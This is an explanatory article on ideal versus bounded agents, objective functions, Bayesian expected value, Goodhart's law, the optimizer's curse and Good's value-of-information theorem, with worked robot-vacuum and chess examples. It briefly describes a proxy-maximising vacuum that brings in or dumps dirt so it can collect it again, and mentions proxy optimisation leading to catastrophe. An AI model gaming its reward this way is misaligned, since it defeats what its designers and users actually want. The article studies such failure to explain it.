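# Ideal agents, limited agents and the choice of objective function

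## Background: objectives, beliefs and limits

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. An objective function defines the agent's goal by giving every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Theorists often reason about an ideal agent, which has unlimited computation, updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and takes the action with the highest expected value. Every agent that people can build is a bounded agent, with limited computation, memory, data or model size. Giving a bounded agent an objective that states exactly what the designer wants may not produce the best results. Researchers disagree about how much easier it would be to choose an objective without these limits, and much of the disagreement arises from different assumptions about where the objective comes from.

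### The parts of an agent

A robot vacuum cleaner is an example of an agent. Its actions are moving, sucking up dirt and staying on its dock. Its observations are its sensor readings. Its beliefs are the probabilities it stores for things it cannot observe directly, such as whether the kitchen floor is dirty. Calling these beliefs does not imply that the robot has a mental life. Its objective scores the outcomes. Computation links these parts. The robot's program uses observations to update the probabilities, predicts the probable outcomes of each action, and uses the objective to choose one. An agent need not represent its objective anywhere. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of an AI textbook, gives the example of a thermostat, which acts to keep a room pleasant but arguably does not know that it prefers this.

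Many of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical signal called reward. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to a probability for each action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines the agent's goal as maximizing expected total reward over the long run, which can mean giving up reward now for more later.

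How much later depends on two things. The planning horizon is the number of steps ahead that the agent considers. Discounting shrinks rewards according to how long they take to arrive, so that the agent maximises

$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that comes ten steps later than another counts for about 35 per cent as much, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent cares only about the next reward. A short horizon and a low discount rate can produce the same short-sighted behaviour for different reasons. Discounting is part of what the agent wants. A short horizon may only reflect how far it has time to look.

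### Beliefs and expected value

The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For an action $a$, evidence $e$ and objective $U$,

$$EV(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a, e)\,U(o),$$

where the sum runs over the outcomes $o$. Bayes' rule governs how the probabilities should change when evidence comes in. The agent's probability for a hypothesis before it takes account of the evidence is the prior, and its probability afterwards is the posterior:

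$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

Under Bayes' rule, an agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the kitchen floor is dirty one day in five, so the robot's prior for "dirty" is 0.2. Its sensor fires on 90 per cent of dirty floors and, by mistake, on 15 per cent of clean ones. Today it fires. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "dirty" and 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 for "clean", so the posterior for "dirty" is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. Cleaning a dirty floor is worth 10 points, and the trip uses 4 points' worth of battery whether or not the floor is dirty. Before the reading, the trip had an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2, so staying on the dock, at 0, was better. After the reading, the trip's expected value is 0.6 × 10 −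 4 = 2, so the robot should go.

On two such days in five, it will find a clean floor and have wasted its battery. It will still have acted correctly, because the correct action is the one that is best on the evidence. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an ideal rational agent as one that takes whatever action it can expect to do best by its performance measure, given everything it has perceived and whatever it knew at the start. In their example, a pedestrian rationally crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off a passing airliner. Stepping into a busy road without looking would still be a bad choice under this definition, because looking first has a higher expected value.

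The probabilities in such a calculation are the agent's own, so perfect rationality does not require omniscience, as Russell and Subramanian (1995) observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. For the same reason, it does not protect an agent from bad beliefs. An action is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected value under a given set of beliefs, even if those beliefs are wildly wrong.

The argument about ideal agents therefore needs correct beliefs, meaning probabilities that match how the world and the designer's objective in fact vary, given the agent's evidence. The robot's 0.6 is correct if the floor is dirty on 60 per cent of the days when the sensor fires. Realisability is a much weaker condition, which requires only that the agent give the truth a non-zero probability. A robot with a prior of 0.01 for "dirty" satisfies it, but after the same reading its posterior is only about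 0.06, so it values the trip at −3.4 points and stays on its dock when it ought to go. A robot with a prior of zero fails the condition, and no reading can raise that probability, because zero times anything is zero. Giving the truth zero probability is one form of misspecification. The other is an error in the assumed link between evidence and truth, such as a wrong figure for how often the sensor fires on clean floors.

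### Whose objective?

The designer's objective is the measure by which the people who build or use an agent judge its behaviour, and the agent's objective is the quantity the agent tries to maximise. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) complain in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that researchers mostly assume the two should be the same and seldom ask whether that is right. The designer and the agent may also have different information. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which examines the idea that maximising reward can express any goal, includes a case in which the designer holds the preferences, the agent maximises the reward, and the designer may observe more than the agent does.

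Designers often cannot easily measure what they want, so they settle for a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in. The owner of a robot vacuum wants a clean floor, but it is easier to weigh the dirt the machine collects. Russell and Norvig warn in a footnote that a clever agent judged by the weight of dirt it collects will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, the machine dumps its dirt back onto the floor and collects it again.

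This is a household example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it. The law comes from economics, where Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when policymakers used them for control. Strathern later gave it its familiar general form, about measures that become targets, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. On ordinary days, more dirt in the bag goes with a cleaner floor, but this correlation does not show that the policy that puts the most dirt in the bag also leaves the cleanest floor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rejects this kind of inference in general. The same paper cautions that optimising a proxy does not always make it harmful, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls cases "benign" when optimising the proxy further continues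 to help.

A poorly chosen objective can be dangerous even when the agent is neither slow nor ignorant. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy that maximises a proxy for the designer's reward. The danger in this model comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". This is an objection to the view that unlimited computation would make the choice of objective unproblematic.

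### The claim in two versions

The claim that an ideal agent would choose the right action has two versions, and they rest on different assumptions.

In the given-objective version, the agent's objective is the designer's objective, and the agent only has to plan. If it also has correct beliefs about the world and unlimited computation, it takes the action that is best by the designer's measure, given the evidence. Sorg and colleagues conjecture something close to this, that an unbounded agent can maximise the designer's reward directly, so the designer gains nothing by giving it a different one. The given-objective version assumes that the designer has managed to write the objective down.

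The uncertain-objective version drops that assumption. Here the agent does not know what the designer wants, but it holds correct beliefs about it, and it averages over the possible objectives $u$ as well as the possible outcomes:

$$EV(a) = \sum_{o,\,u} P(o, u \mid a, e)\,u(o).$$

Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the owner of the robot in the earlier example wants the floor clean now, which makes the trip worth +2, and a 30 per cent chance that the owner has just got a baby to sleep and would rate the trip at −10. The expected value is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−10) = −1.6, so the robot should stay where it is. The 70 per cent is correct only if seven in ten of the owners who would have given this robot the same evidence want the floor clean now. The calculation also requires a common scale for comparing a clean floor for one kind of owner with a woken baby for the other.

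An agent of this sort need not take its instructions literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, written with particular situations in mind. For example, a reward for collected dirt is good evidence that the owner wants clean floors, but very poor evidence that the owner wants the robot to empty its bag onto the carpet to collect the dirt again.

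Between them, the two versions draw on four idealisations:

- The agent has unlimited computation, and can follow every plan to its end before it has to act.
- It has unlimited evidence.
- It has correct beliefs about the world, including what each action would lead to.
- It has correct beliefs about the objective. (The given-objective version simply stipulates the objective.)

An agent can have some of these without the others. Dovetail's *Ideal agent*, a page by a group that works on the theory of agents, divides an agent into its values, its model of the world and its planning, and allows that an agent may be ideal in some respects and not in others. Unlimited computation does not by itself repair a prior of zero. Unlimited evidence differs from the others because an agent does not strictly need it to act correctly. The robot, for example, acted correctly with one sensor reading. Unlimited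 evidence still matters because it is the usual explanation of how an agent would come to have correct beliefs, and because the choice that is best on the evidence turns out badly less often when there is more evidence.

All four rest on a further assumption. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, traditional models treat the agent as separate from its environment and able to model it in every detail. A real agent is part of the world it models, so its model has to fit inside that world.

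### Chess in principle and in practice

Chess is useful for studying computation alone, because the rules are known, both players see the whole board, and nobody disputes what counts as winning. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a perfect player. This player lists every legal move from the current position, then every reply, and so on to the end of each possible game. The rules guarantee that every game ends, in a win, a loss or a draw. The player then works backwards from these endings. A position is won for White if it is White's turn and at least one move leads to a position won for White, or if it is Black's turn and every move leads to one. Applying this reasoning back to the current position shows whether it is won, drawn or lost, and which moves preserve that result.

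Shannon then estimated the computation required. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about $10^{120}$ variations. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move, though the division actually gives about $10^{106}$ years. A dictionary of all positions is no more practical, since it would need roughly $10^{43}$ entries.

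The perfect player can be described briefly, but nobody can run it. Russell and Subramanian call a program "calculatively rational" if it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started thinking, and remark that such a chess program might take $10^{50}$ times too long. In most settings, answering late is itself a mistake. *Computational Limits*, from the same textbook as the thermostat example, points out that spending ten minutes working out what would have been best ten minutes ago is of little use.

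As a practical alternative, Shannon proposed looking a few moves ahead, assuming that the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and scoring the positions at the end of the search with a rough formula. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1, while the king counts 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else. The formula also subtracts a little for weak pawns and adds a little for mobility. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also searched part of the way to the end of the game and scored the positions it reached.

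An unlimited chess player's objective needs only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss. Shannon imagined two such players looking at the pieces for a moment, then either agreeing a draw or one of them resigning before the first move. A limited player needs a much more detailed formula for evaluating positions, and its scores can be misleading. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, White is briefly a queen ahead, and a program playing White that stops its search there will rate the position as winning.

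Sutton and Barto warn against putting this sort of knowledge into the reward, because a chess agent rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. They prefer to build the knowledge into the agent's starting policy or its initial estimates of long-run value. But a program that looks only two moves ahead plays the same way whether the piece count is a belief about who will win or a goal in its own right, since in both cases it picks the move that leads to the highest count.

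## Why correct beliefs and unlimited computation lead to the right action

For an ideal agent, unlike a chess program that looks only two moves ahead, it matters a great deal whether a proxy such as the piece count is a goal or evidence. An agent whose goal is the proxy takes the action with the highest score. An agent that uses the proxy as evidence estimates how good each action is, given all the scores, and may well choose a different one. If its beliefs are correct and its computation is unlimited, no other way of choosing on the same evidence does better on average. The proof is short, but these are demanding assumptions.

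### The argument and its proof

Let $V(a)$ be the true value of action $a$, measured by the designer's objective, and let $U(a)$ now stand for the score that a proxy gives it. The agent sees the scores of all the available actions, written $U$ for short, but not the true values. The argument has five premises:

1. The designer judges a way of choosing by the true value it brings on average.
2. The agent has correct beliefs about the true values, given the scores.
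3. The agent has enough computation to work out $E[V(a) \mid U]$, the average true value of action $a$ given the scores, for every action.
4. It takes the action for which this average is highest. Call that action $a^*$.
5. The true values do not depend on the method by which the agent chooses.

Now take any other rule for choosing on the same evidence. Once the scores are in, the rule picks some action $d$, and

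$$E[V(d) \mid U] \;\le\; \max_a E[V(a) \mid U] \;=\; E[V(a^*) \mid U].$$

This holds for every possible set of scores, so it also holds on average over all of them. It holds whether the rule is "take the highest score" or "never do anything unusual". Tossing a coin between actions does not help either, because an average of several numbers cannot exceed the highest of them.

The agent's forecast for $a^*$, $E[V(a^*) \mid U]$, is also right on average. Because the agent's beliefs are correct, the forecast equals the average value that $a^*$ in fact yields in situations with those scores. Choosing the action with the highest forecast doesn't make that forecast too high, because the posterior for each action is already conditioned on all the scores, and the choice adds no new evidence about any of the actions.

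The *AISC team report*, written in 2023 by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, makes this argument under the slogan "Bayes beats Goodhart". The slogan refers to the fact that, under these premises, the posterior mean still tracks true value when the agent optimises it.

The proof applies whether the agent is given its objective or is uncertain about it. Not knowing what the designer wants adds to the agent's uncertainty about $V(a)$ but doesn't change the algebra.

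### The optimizer's curse

Compare an agent that simply takes the action with the highest score. Suppose the proxy is as good as one could reasonably ask for, in that each score is the true value plus an error that averages zero, whatever the true values are. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who takes such estimates at face value and picks the highest should still expect to be disappointed. If $\hat{a}$ is the action with the highest score, then for any true values

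$$E[U(\hat{a}) \mid V] \;\ge\; \max_a V(a) \;\ge\; E[V(\hat{a}) \mid V].$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best action, and that score equals the action's true value on average. The right-hand one holds because no action has a higher true value than the best one. So the score of the chosen action is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and usually higher. Each score is unbiased on its own, but an action is more likely to be chosen if its error is positive.

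*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments after a randomised experiment, divides the disappointment, which is the gap between what the experimenter expects from the chosen treatment and what it delivers, into two parts. The first is how far the winning estimate lies above the true outcome of the best treatment. The second is regret, which is how far the chosen treatment falls short of the best one. Only regret is a loss, while the first part is a forecasting error that matters if someone has made plans based on the forecast.

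In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options each have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the chooser expects 0.85 and gets zero, but there is no regret because no other choice would have done better. With 30 such options, the disappointment grows to about 2, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook, as quoted in the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

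The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in that paper's simulation. With three true values spaced one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported, and the chooser finds the best option 73 per cent of the time. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent.

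*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, which need not lead to a bad decision. This is right when all the estimates are equally reliable and the agent had no prior reason to favour any option. Correcting for the errors then shrinks every estimate in the same proportion, so the same option still ranks highest.

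As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as evidence, combining it with a prior by Bayes' rule, and ranking the options by their posterior means. They explain that raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, but the chooser knows only the estimates and so needs numbers that are unbiased given those. Posterior means have that property by construction.

### A high score against a reliable one

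The remedy changes the decision when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and errors are normal too. Option A has a score of 3 and an error variance of 4, while option B has a score of 1.5 and an error variance of 0.25.

For normal distributions and a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean is the score multiplied by

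$$\frac{\text{prior variance}}{\text{prior variance} + \text{error variance}}.$$

This fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in value. Scores as noisy as A's have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and real differences account for 1 of that 5. The fraction for A is therefore 1 / 5 = 0.2, and the posterior mean is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. For B the fraction is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, and the posterior mean is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

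An agent that maximises the proxy takes A, expects 3 and gets 0.6 on average. The Bayesian agent takes B and gets 1.2 on average, as it expects. It would prefer A only if A scored above 6. If the errors are independent, A is in fact the better option in about 27 per cent of the situations that produce these two scores, but the agent cannot tell which situations those are, so it should take B every time.

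When errors are normal and of a known typical size, an option with a higher score always has a higher posterior mean. The AISC team worked through cases where this fails. In one, true values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the typical size of the error varies between actions without the agent being able to see it. If an action scores 3, at least 2.5 of that must be error. This action's errors are therefore probably large, so its score says little about its true value, and its posterior mean falls back towards zero. A more moderate score is much better evidence, so the ideal agent passes over the action with the highest score.

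A higher score can even indicate a lower true value. In a case called "Goodhart's rollercoaster", the errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1, and true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5. An action that scores 0.45 is probably worth about 0.45, but one that scores 0.55 is probably worth about −0.45, with an error close to 1. An agent with correct beliefs about the errors handles such cases without any special rule against extreme scores.

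In all these examples, the agent starts with a prior. Sometimes it can instead estimate one from the scores. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* proposed a choice between ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50, which is exactly how many coins it holds. On the other nine, the label is the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and these labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine actually hold 45 coins, including the one labelled 60. The agent doesn't know this, but the nine labels average about 49 and have a standard deviation of about 8, which is roughly what the dice alone would produce. The nine boxes therefore probably hold similar numbers of coins, a little under 50, so the box with the exact label is the best choice.

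Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, do something similar at Meta, where teams test product changes on users and launch the ones that seem to work. Their method uses past experiments to estimate how widely true effects vary, then pulls each new estimate towards zero accordingly. They also address a long-running disagreement among statisticians about whether a Bayesian needs a further correction for having picked a winner. They find that the posterior needs no correction if every experiment tests a different change, but does need one if a company tests the same change many times and counts only the successful tests. The failed tests are also evidence, so an agent with correct beliefs would have to allow for their omission.

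### A thousand things people might care about

In the two-option example, the agent knows what counts as value and is unsure only how much of it each option has. In Armstrong's model from *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, the agent is unsure what counts as value. The model has 1,005 variables that people might care about, each of which starts at zero and can only go up. The agent knows that people care about five particular variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 to invest, and investing $x$ in a variable raises it to about $\sqrt{x}$, so each further unit raises the variable by less than the one before.

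Armstrong gives the agent three objectives in turn. If the objective is the mean of the five known variables, the agent puts 200 into each, which raises them to about 14. It leaves the other 100 things people care about at zero, which is a standard case of Goodhart's law.

Next, Armstrong makes the objective the mean of all 105 variables that matter. The agent cannot calculate this mean, but it can calculate the expected value, because each unknown variable has a one in ten chance of being in the set. In the simplest case, the best plan puts about 67 units into each known variable and two thirds of a unit into each unknown one, which raises them to about 8.2 and 0.8 respectively. The expected mean over the 105 variables is then 1.17, compared with 0.67 when the agent invests only in the five known variables.

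Armstrong also makes between 1 and 99 of the unknown variables "stiff", meaning much harder to raise. According to the post, raising a stiff variable to a given value takes 40 times the usual investment, but the results fit a harsher rule, under which the same investment yields one fortieth of the value. Stiff variables are as likely to matter as the other unknown ones, but the agent leaves them barely above zero because spending its budget on other variables raises the mean more.

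Armstrong objects that human value is "fragile", meaning that a world with none of something people care about may be bad however well it does on everything else. The third objective is therefore the minimum of the 105 variables. Since at most 99 variables are stiff, at least one of the ordinary unknown ones must matter, so the agent raises all the ordinary variables and the five known ones to the same level. When only a few variables are stiff, it invests little in them and gambles that none of them matters. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that none matters is below 2 per cent, and the agent has to treat its objective as the minimum of all 1,005. Even with no stiff variables, spreading the budget equally leaves every variable at about 1, when the five known ones could have reached 14.

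Armstrong concludes that anyone tempted to give up on maximising expected value should first check whether the objective includes everything they know. The model supports this, but it also shows how much the designer has to contribute. All three agents maximise expected value flawlessly. The improvements came from Armstrong, who added the facts that 100 other variables matter and that neglecting any of them is a disaster. The first agent would not have learned either fact from more computation.

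The model also assumes a complete list of variables, each of which people either want to be high or do not care about. Armstrong acknowledges that a real agent might have no such list, and might suspect that people care about something without knowing whether they want more or less of it. In replies to readers, he accepts that the model does not cover rivals who exploit the agent's behaviour, or values that change. A 2021 follow-up, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, argues that the list can be somewhat imprecise as long as it includes everything that matters. The follow-up also compares maximising a weighted sum with maximising the minimum, and the sum does better in one comparison. An agent that is cautious by rule loses value when the true objective does not call for caution.

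### Why free information does not hurt

An agent can often gather more evidence before it acts. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that doing so never lowers expected value, as long as gathering the evidence uses no time or other resources.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the puzzle Good was trying to solve. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had imagined betting on a racehorse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that and much more information about the race. On the theory Ayer was criticising, both probabilities are correct relative to their own evidence, so it is hard to say why a gambler should prefer the better-informed one. Good answered that betting on the better-informed probability gives a higher expected payoff. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the proof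 in an unpublished note in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

Suppose the observation has possible results $e_1, e_2, \dots$ An agent that chooses now has to take the same action whatever the result would have been. An agent that looks first can take the best action for each result:

$$\max_a \sum_k P(e_k)\,E[V(a) \mid e_k] \;\le\; \sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a E[V(a) \mid e_k].$$

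The left side is the expected value of choosing now, and the right side is the expected value of looking first. The two sides are equal only if one action would be best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this inequality to tax policy. A government that picks the best tax regime for each state separately will leave people with at least as much total income as one that imposes a single regime on the whole country.

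For example, without its dirt sensor, the robot vacuum stays on its dock every day and scores 0. The sensor fires on 30 per cent of days, when the trip to the kitchen is worth 2 points. On the other days the trip would be worth about −3.7, so the robot stays put. The sensor raises the expected value from 0 to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points a day. If each reading used more than 0.6 points' worth of battery, the robot would do better without the sensor.

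Good's theorem and the optimizer's curse rest on the same inequality, that the average of the highest numbers is at least as great as the highest of the averages. The difference is a real gain from being able to respond to the evidence when the numbers are posterior means, but some or all of it is error when they are noisy estimates taken at face value. The post on Gelman's blog considers a decision tree in which chance first settles the situation and someone then picks the option with the higher estimated payoff. Averaging those higher estimates overstates the value of the tree. An agent that planned with raw estimates would likewise overestimate the benefit of gathering evidence before acting.

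Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, extends Good's theorem from outside information to what an agent learns by thinking for longer. The extension mainly requires that the agent trusts the process, so that its present probabilities equal the average of the ones it expects to end up with. If thinking uses no time or other resources, more of it never lowers expected value. This guarantee holds for an agent with unlimited computation, but a bounded agent loses it because its thinking takes time. The theorem also applies to information from people, which matters for the off-switch game, a model in which a robot decides whether to let a person turn it off.

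Good's conclusion depends on several conditions. "Free" has to mean that the observation takes no money, time or other resources and forgoes no opportunities. The observation must also not interfere with the thing observed. In Skyrms's example, taken from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it, which uses it up. Finally, the agent must be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best action. For example, a prisoner who expects a captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever he sees would do better not to look.

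Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes one of the less obvious exceptions. An agent is choosing between reading a crime novel and a biography, and can first find out who the novel's villain is. The information is free, but it spoils the novel. One can reply that reading a novel with a known ending is a different action from reading it in suspense, so the agent no longer has the same options after finding out, and the theorem does not apply.

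Ahmed and Salow give a harder case. An unmarked clock has one hand that can point in 60 directions, and a glance shows its position only to within one step either way. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the agent pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and loses. If the number is even, the agent bets on odd and loses again. It would have done better not to look, because without looking it would have thought both bets too expensive. The example works only if the agent cannot tell exactly what its evidence is. If it knew that its evidence was "52, 53 or 54", it could work out that the hand was at 53. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can be unable to tell what its evidence is, but an ideal agent that knew its own evidence precisely would avoid these losses.

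The theorem also fails for evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news of having done it would be. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone. An evidential agent takes only the closed box, and Skyrms points out that it will also refuse a free look inside. After looking, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. Cases like this break the assumption that the true values have nothing to do with how the agent chooses. That assumption is harmless for most decisions, such as whether to clean a kitchen floor, but less safe for an agent whose behaviour other people or machines can predict.

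### What "right" means in the proof

The algebra is valid for any set of beliefs, including wrong ones. Suppose the agent in the two-option example wrongly thinks that A's error variance is 0.25, the same as B's. It calculates a posterior mean of 2.4 for A, takes A, and gets 0.6 on average. According to its own beliefs, it made the best possible choice and an unbiased forecast. The proof needs the premise of correct beliefs to show that the choice is actually the best on average and the forecast actually unbiased.

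The premise that the agent's beliefs are correct is clear enough when the uncertainty comes from a die or a well-studied sensor, but less clear when it is about what people value. The AISC team describe themselves as "philosophically confused" about what makes a belief distribution the ideal one, and Demski asks in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* whether the true objective is in any objective sense a sample from the agent's distribution. Computation is also a practical obstacle. Demski and Garrabrant write that Goodhart's law is easiest to beat when it arises from an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal, since one can "just use Bayes", but that even then the calculations are very often intractable.

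The proof also assumes that the right action is the one with the highest expected value. That action can sacrifice one candidate objective entirely for another. Suppose a robot vacuum has ten minutes of battery, and there is a 51 per cent chance that its owner cares only about the kitchen and a 49 per cent chance that the owner cares only about the workshop. If each minute in the right room is worth one point, spending all ten minutes in the kitchen has an expected value of 5.1, while an even split has 5. The robot therefore spends all its time in the kitchen, which leaves a 49 per cent chance that the owner gets nothing.

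The best plan changes if the first few minutes in a room do more good than later ones. If the value of time in a room equals the square root of the minutes spent there, the best plan gives the kitchen about 5.2 minutes and the workshop 4.8. An ideal agent hedges only if the candidate objectives make hedging the best plan, not out of prudence. This is why Armstrong's agent behaved so differently with a minimum than with a mean.

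The sacrifice can be much worse than a dirty workshop. If an action is worth +10 under an objective with a probability of 95 per cent, and −100 under one with a probability of 5 per cent, its expected value is 4.5, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing. Someone who finds this unacceptable can argue that −100 understates how bad the unlikely case would be, and that an agent with correct beliefs would have used a larger loss. That keeps the proof intact, but the agent's beliefs must then also be right about how bad unlikely outcomes are. They can instead deny that a good average makes up for such an outcome. This rejects the proof's first premise, which no amount of computation or evidence can establish.

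## Whether unlimited time produces correct beliefs about the world

The argument for ideal agents assumes that they have correct beliefs. Whether unlimited time justifies this assumption depends on whether the time is for computing or for observing. An agent with unlimited time to compute can apply Bayes' rule exactly to as many hypotheses as it likes, but a robot vacuum can't work out how often the kitchen floor is dirty by computation alone. It might find out if it had unlimited time to observe. Several theorems show that an agent that observes for long enough will predict well, provided it gave the truth some probability at the start. Learning to act well is harder, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

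### What an agent can learn by watching

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under one condition, agents who start with different beliefs and watch the same endless stream of data will come to agree. Let $P$ be an agent's beliefs about the whole stream and $Q$ the true probabilities. *Merging of Opinions*, a QuantEcon lecture on the theorem, states the condition that every event with positive probability under $Q$ also has positive probability under $P$. The agent's forecasts of the entire future then approach the true ones with $Q$-probability 1, where the distance between two forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event.

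The condition is called absolute continuity. When two agents each satisfy it with respect to the other, they agree on which events are possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) explain in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. This is more demanding than it sounds, because the events include facts about the infinite future. Suppose a robot is certain that the floor has an independent 50 per cent chance of being dirty each day. It thinks any particular sequence of a thousand days is possible, but it gives zero probability to the long-run share of dirty days being 60 per cent. If that is the true share, the theorem does not apply.

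Realisability guarantees the condition. If an agent gives the true process a prior of $w > 0$, then it gives every event at least $w$ times its true probability, so it never gives zero probability to an event that can happen.

The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes or how many mistakes come first. Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s and 1970s supplies such a limit. Solomonoff's prior treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data, and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$, so that each extra bit halves it. Let $M$ be the resulting average forecast and $K$ the length of the shortest program that produces the actual sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots$ Then

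$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - M(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})\bigr) \;\le\; K \ln 2.$$

Each term on the left is the probability that the agent gave to something other than what happened next. The proof in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* uses the fact that $1 - p$ is never more than $-\ln p$. Summing $-\ln p$ over all the predictions gives $-\ln$ of the probability of the whole sequence, and that probability is at least $2^{-K}$ because the true program alone contributes that much. For a hypothesis of 100 bits, the total error over all time is at most $100 \ln 2$, or about 69.

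Suppose the data are zeros and ones, and the agent always guesses the digit it considers more probable. Whenever it is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight have made a false prediction and drop out. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below $2^{-100}$, the weight of the true program, so the agent makes at most 100 wrong guesses.

A random process has no single correct next symbol, so the predictor's forecasts are compared with those of someone who knows the true probabilities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound of $\ln(1/w)$ on the expected sum of squared distances between the two sets of forecasts, where $w$ is the prior probability of the true process.

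These results are strong, but they do not show when the errors occur. If a world follows one simple rule for a million days and then switches to another, specifying the date of the switch adds only about 20 bits to its program, and the agent may have no warning. The figure of 100 bits also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes $K$ by at most a constant, but the constant can be large. No real computer can calculate Solomonoff's forecasts exactly, however long it runs.

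### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

If the agent gives the truth a prior of zero, $\ln(1/w)$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The outcome then depends on the hypotheses the agent does have.

If none of an agent's hypotheses is true, it often settles on the nearest wrong one, which is the one that gives the highest average log probability to what actually happens. (Logarithms are used because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities.) Suppose the floor is dirty on 60 per cent of days, but the robot considers only 50 per cent and 90 per cent. The average logarithm is −0.69 for the 50 per cent hypothesis and −0.98 for the other, so the robot becomes practically certain of 50 per cent within a few months. It then values an unaided trip to the kitchen at 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 point, when the true value is 2, but still correctly decides to go. If the battery penalty were 5.5 points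 instead of 4, the robot would wrongly stay on its dock, however many more days it observed.

Beliefs can also keep swinging for ever. Suppose the floor is dirty on half of all days, at random, but the robot considers only two hypotheses, that it is dirty on 30 per cent of days or on 70 per cent, which are equally far from the truth. Its owner reports the state of the floor every evening. Each dirty day multiplies the odds in favour of 70 per cent by 7/3, and each clean day divides them by the same amount. Once dirty days are ten ahead, the robot is 99.98 per cent sure of the 70 per cent hypothesis. But because dirty and clean days are equally likely, the lead switches between them infinitely often, and the robot will later be just as sure of 30 per cent, then of 70 per cent again. The trip is worth 1 point every day, but while the robot believes in 30 per cent, it values the trip at −1 and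 stays where it is.

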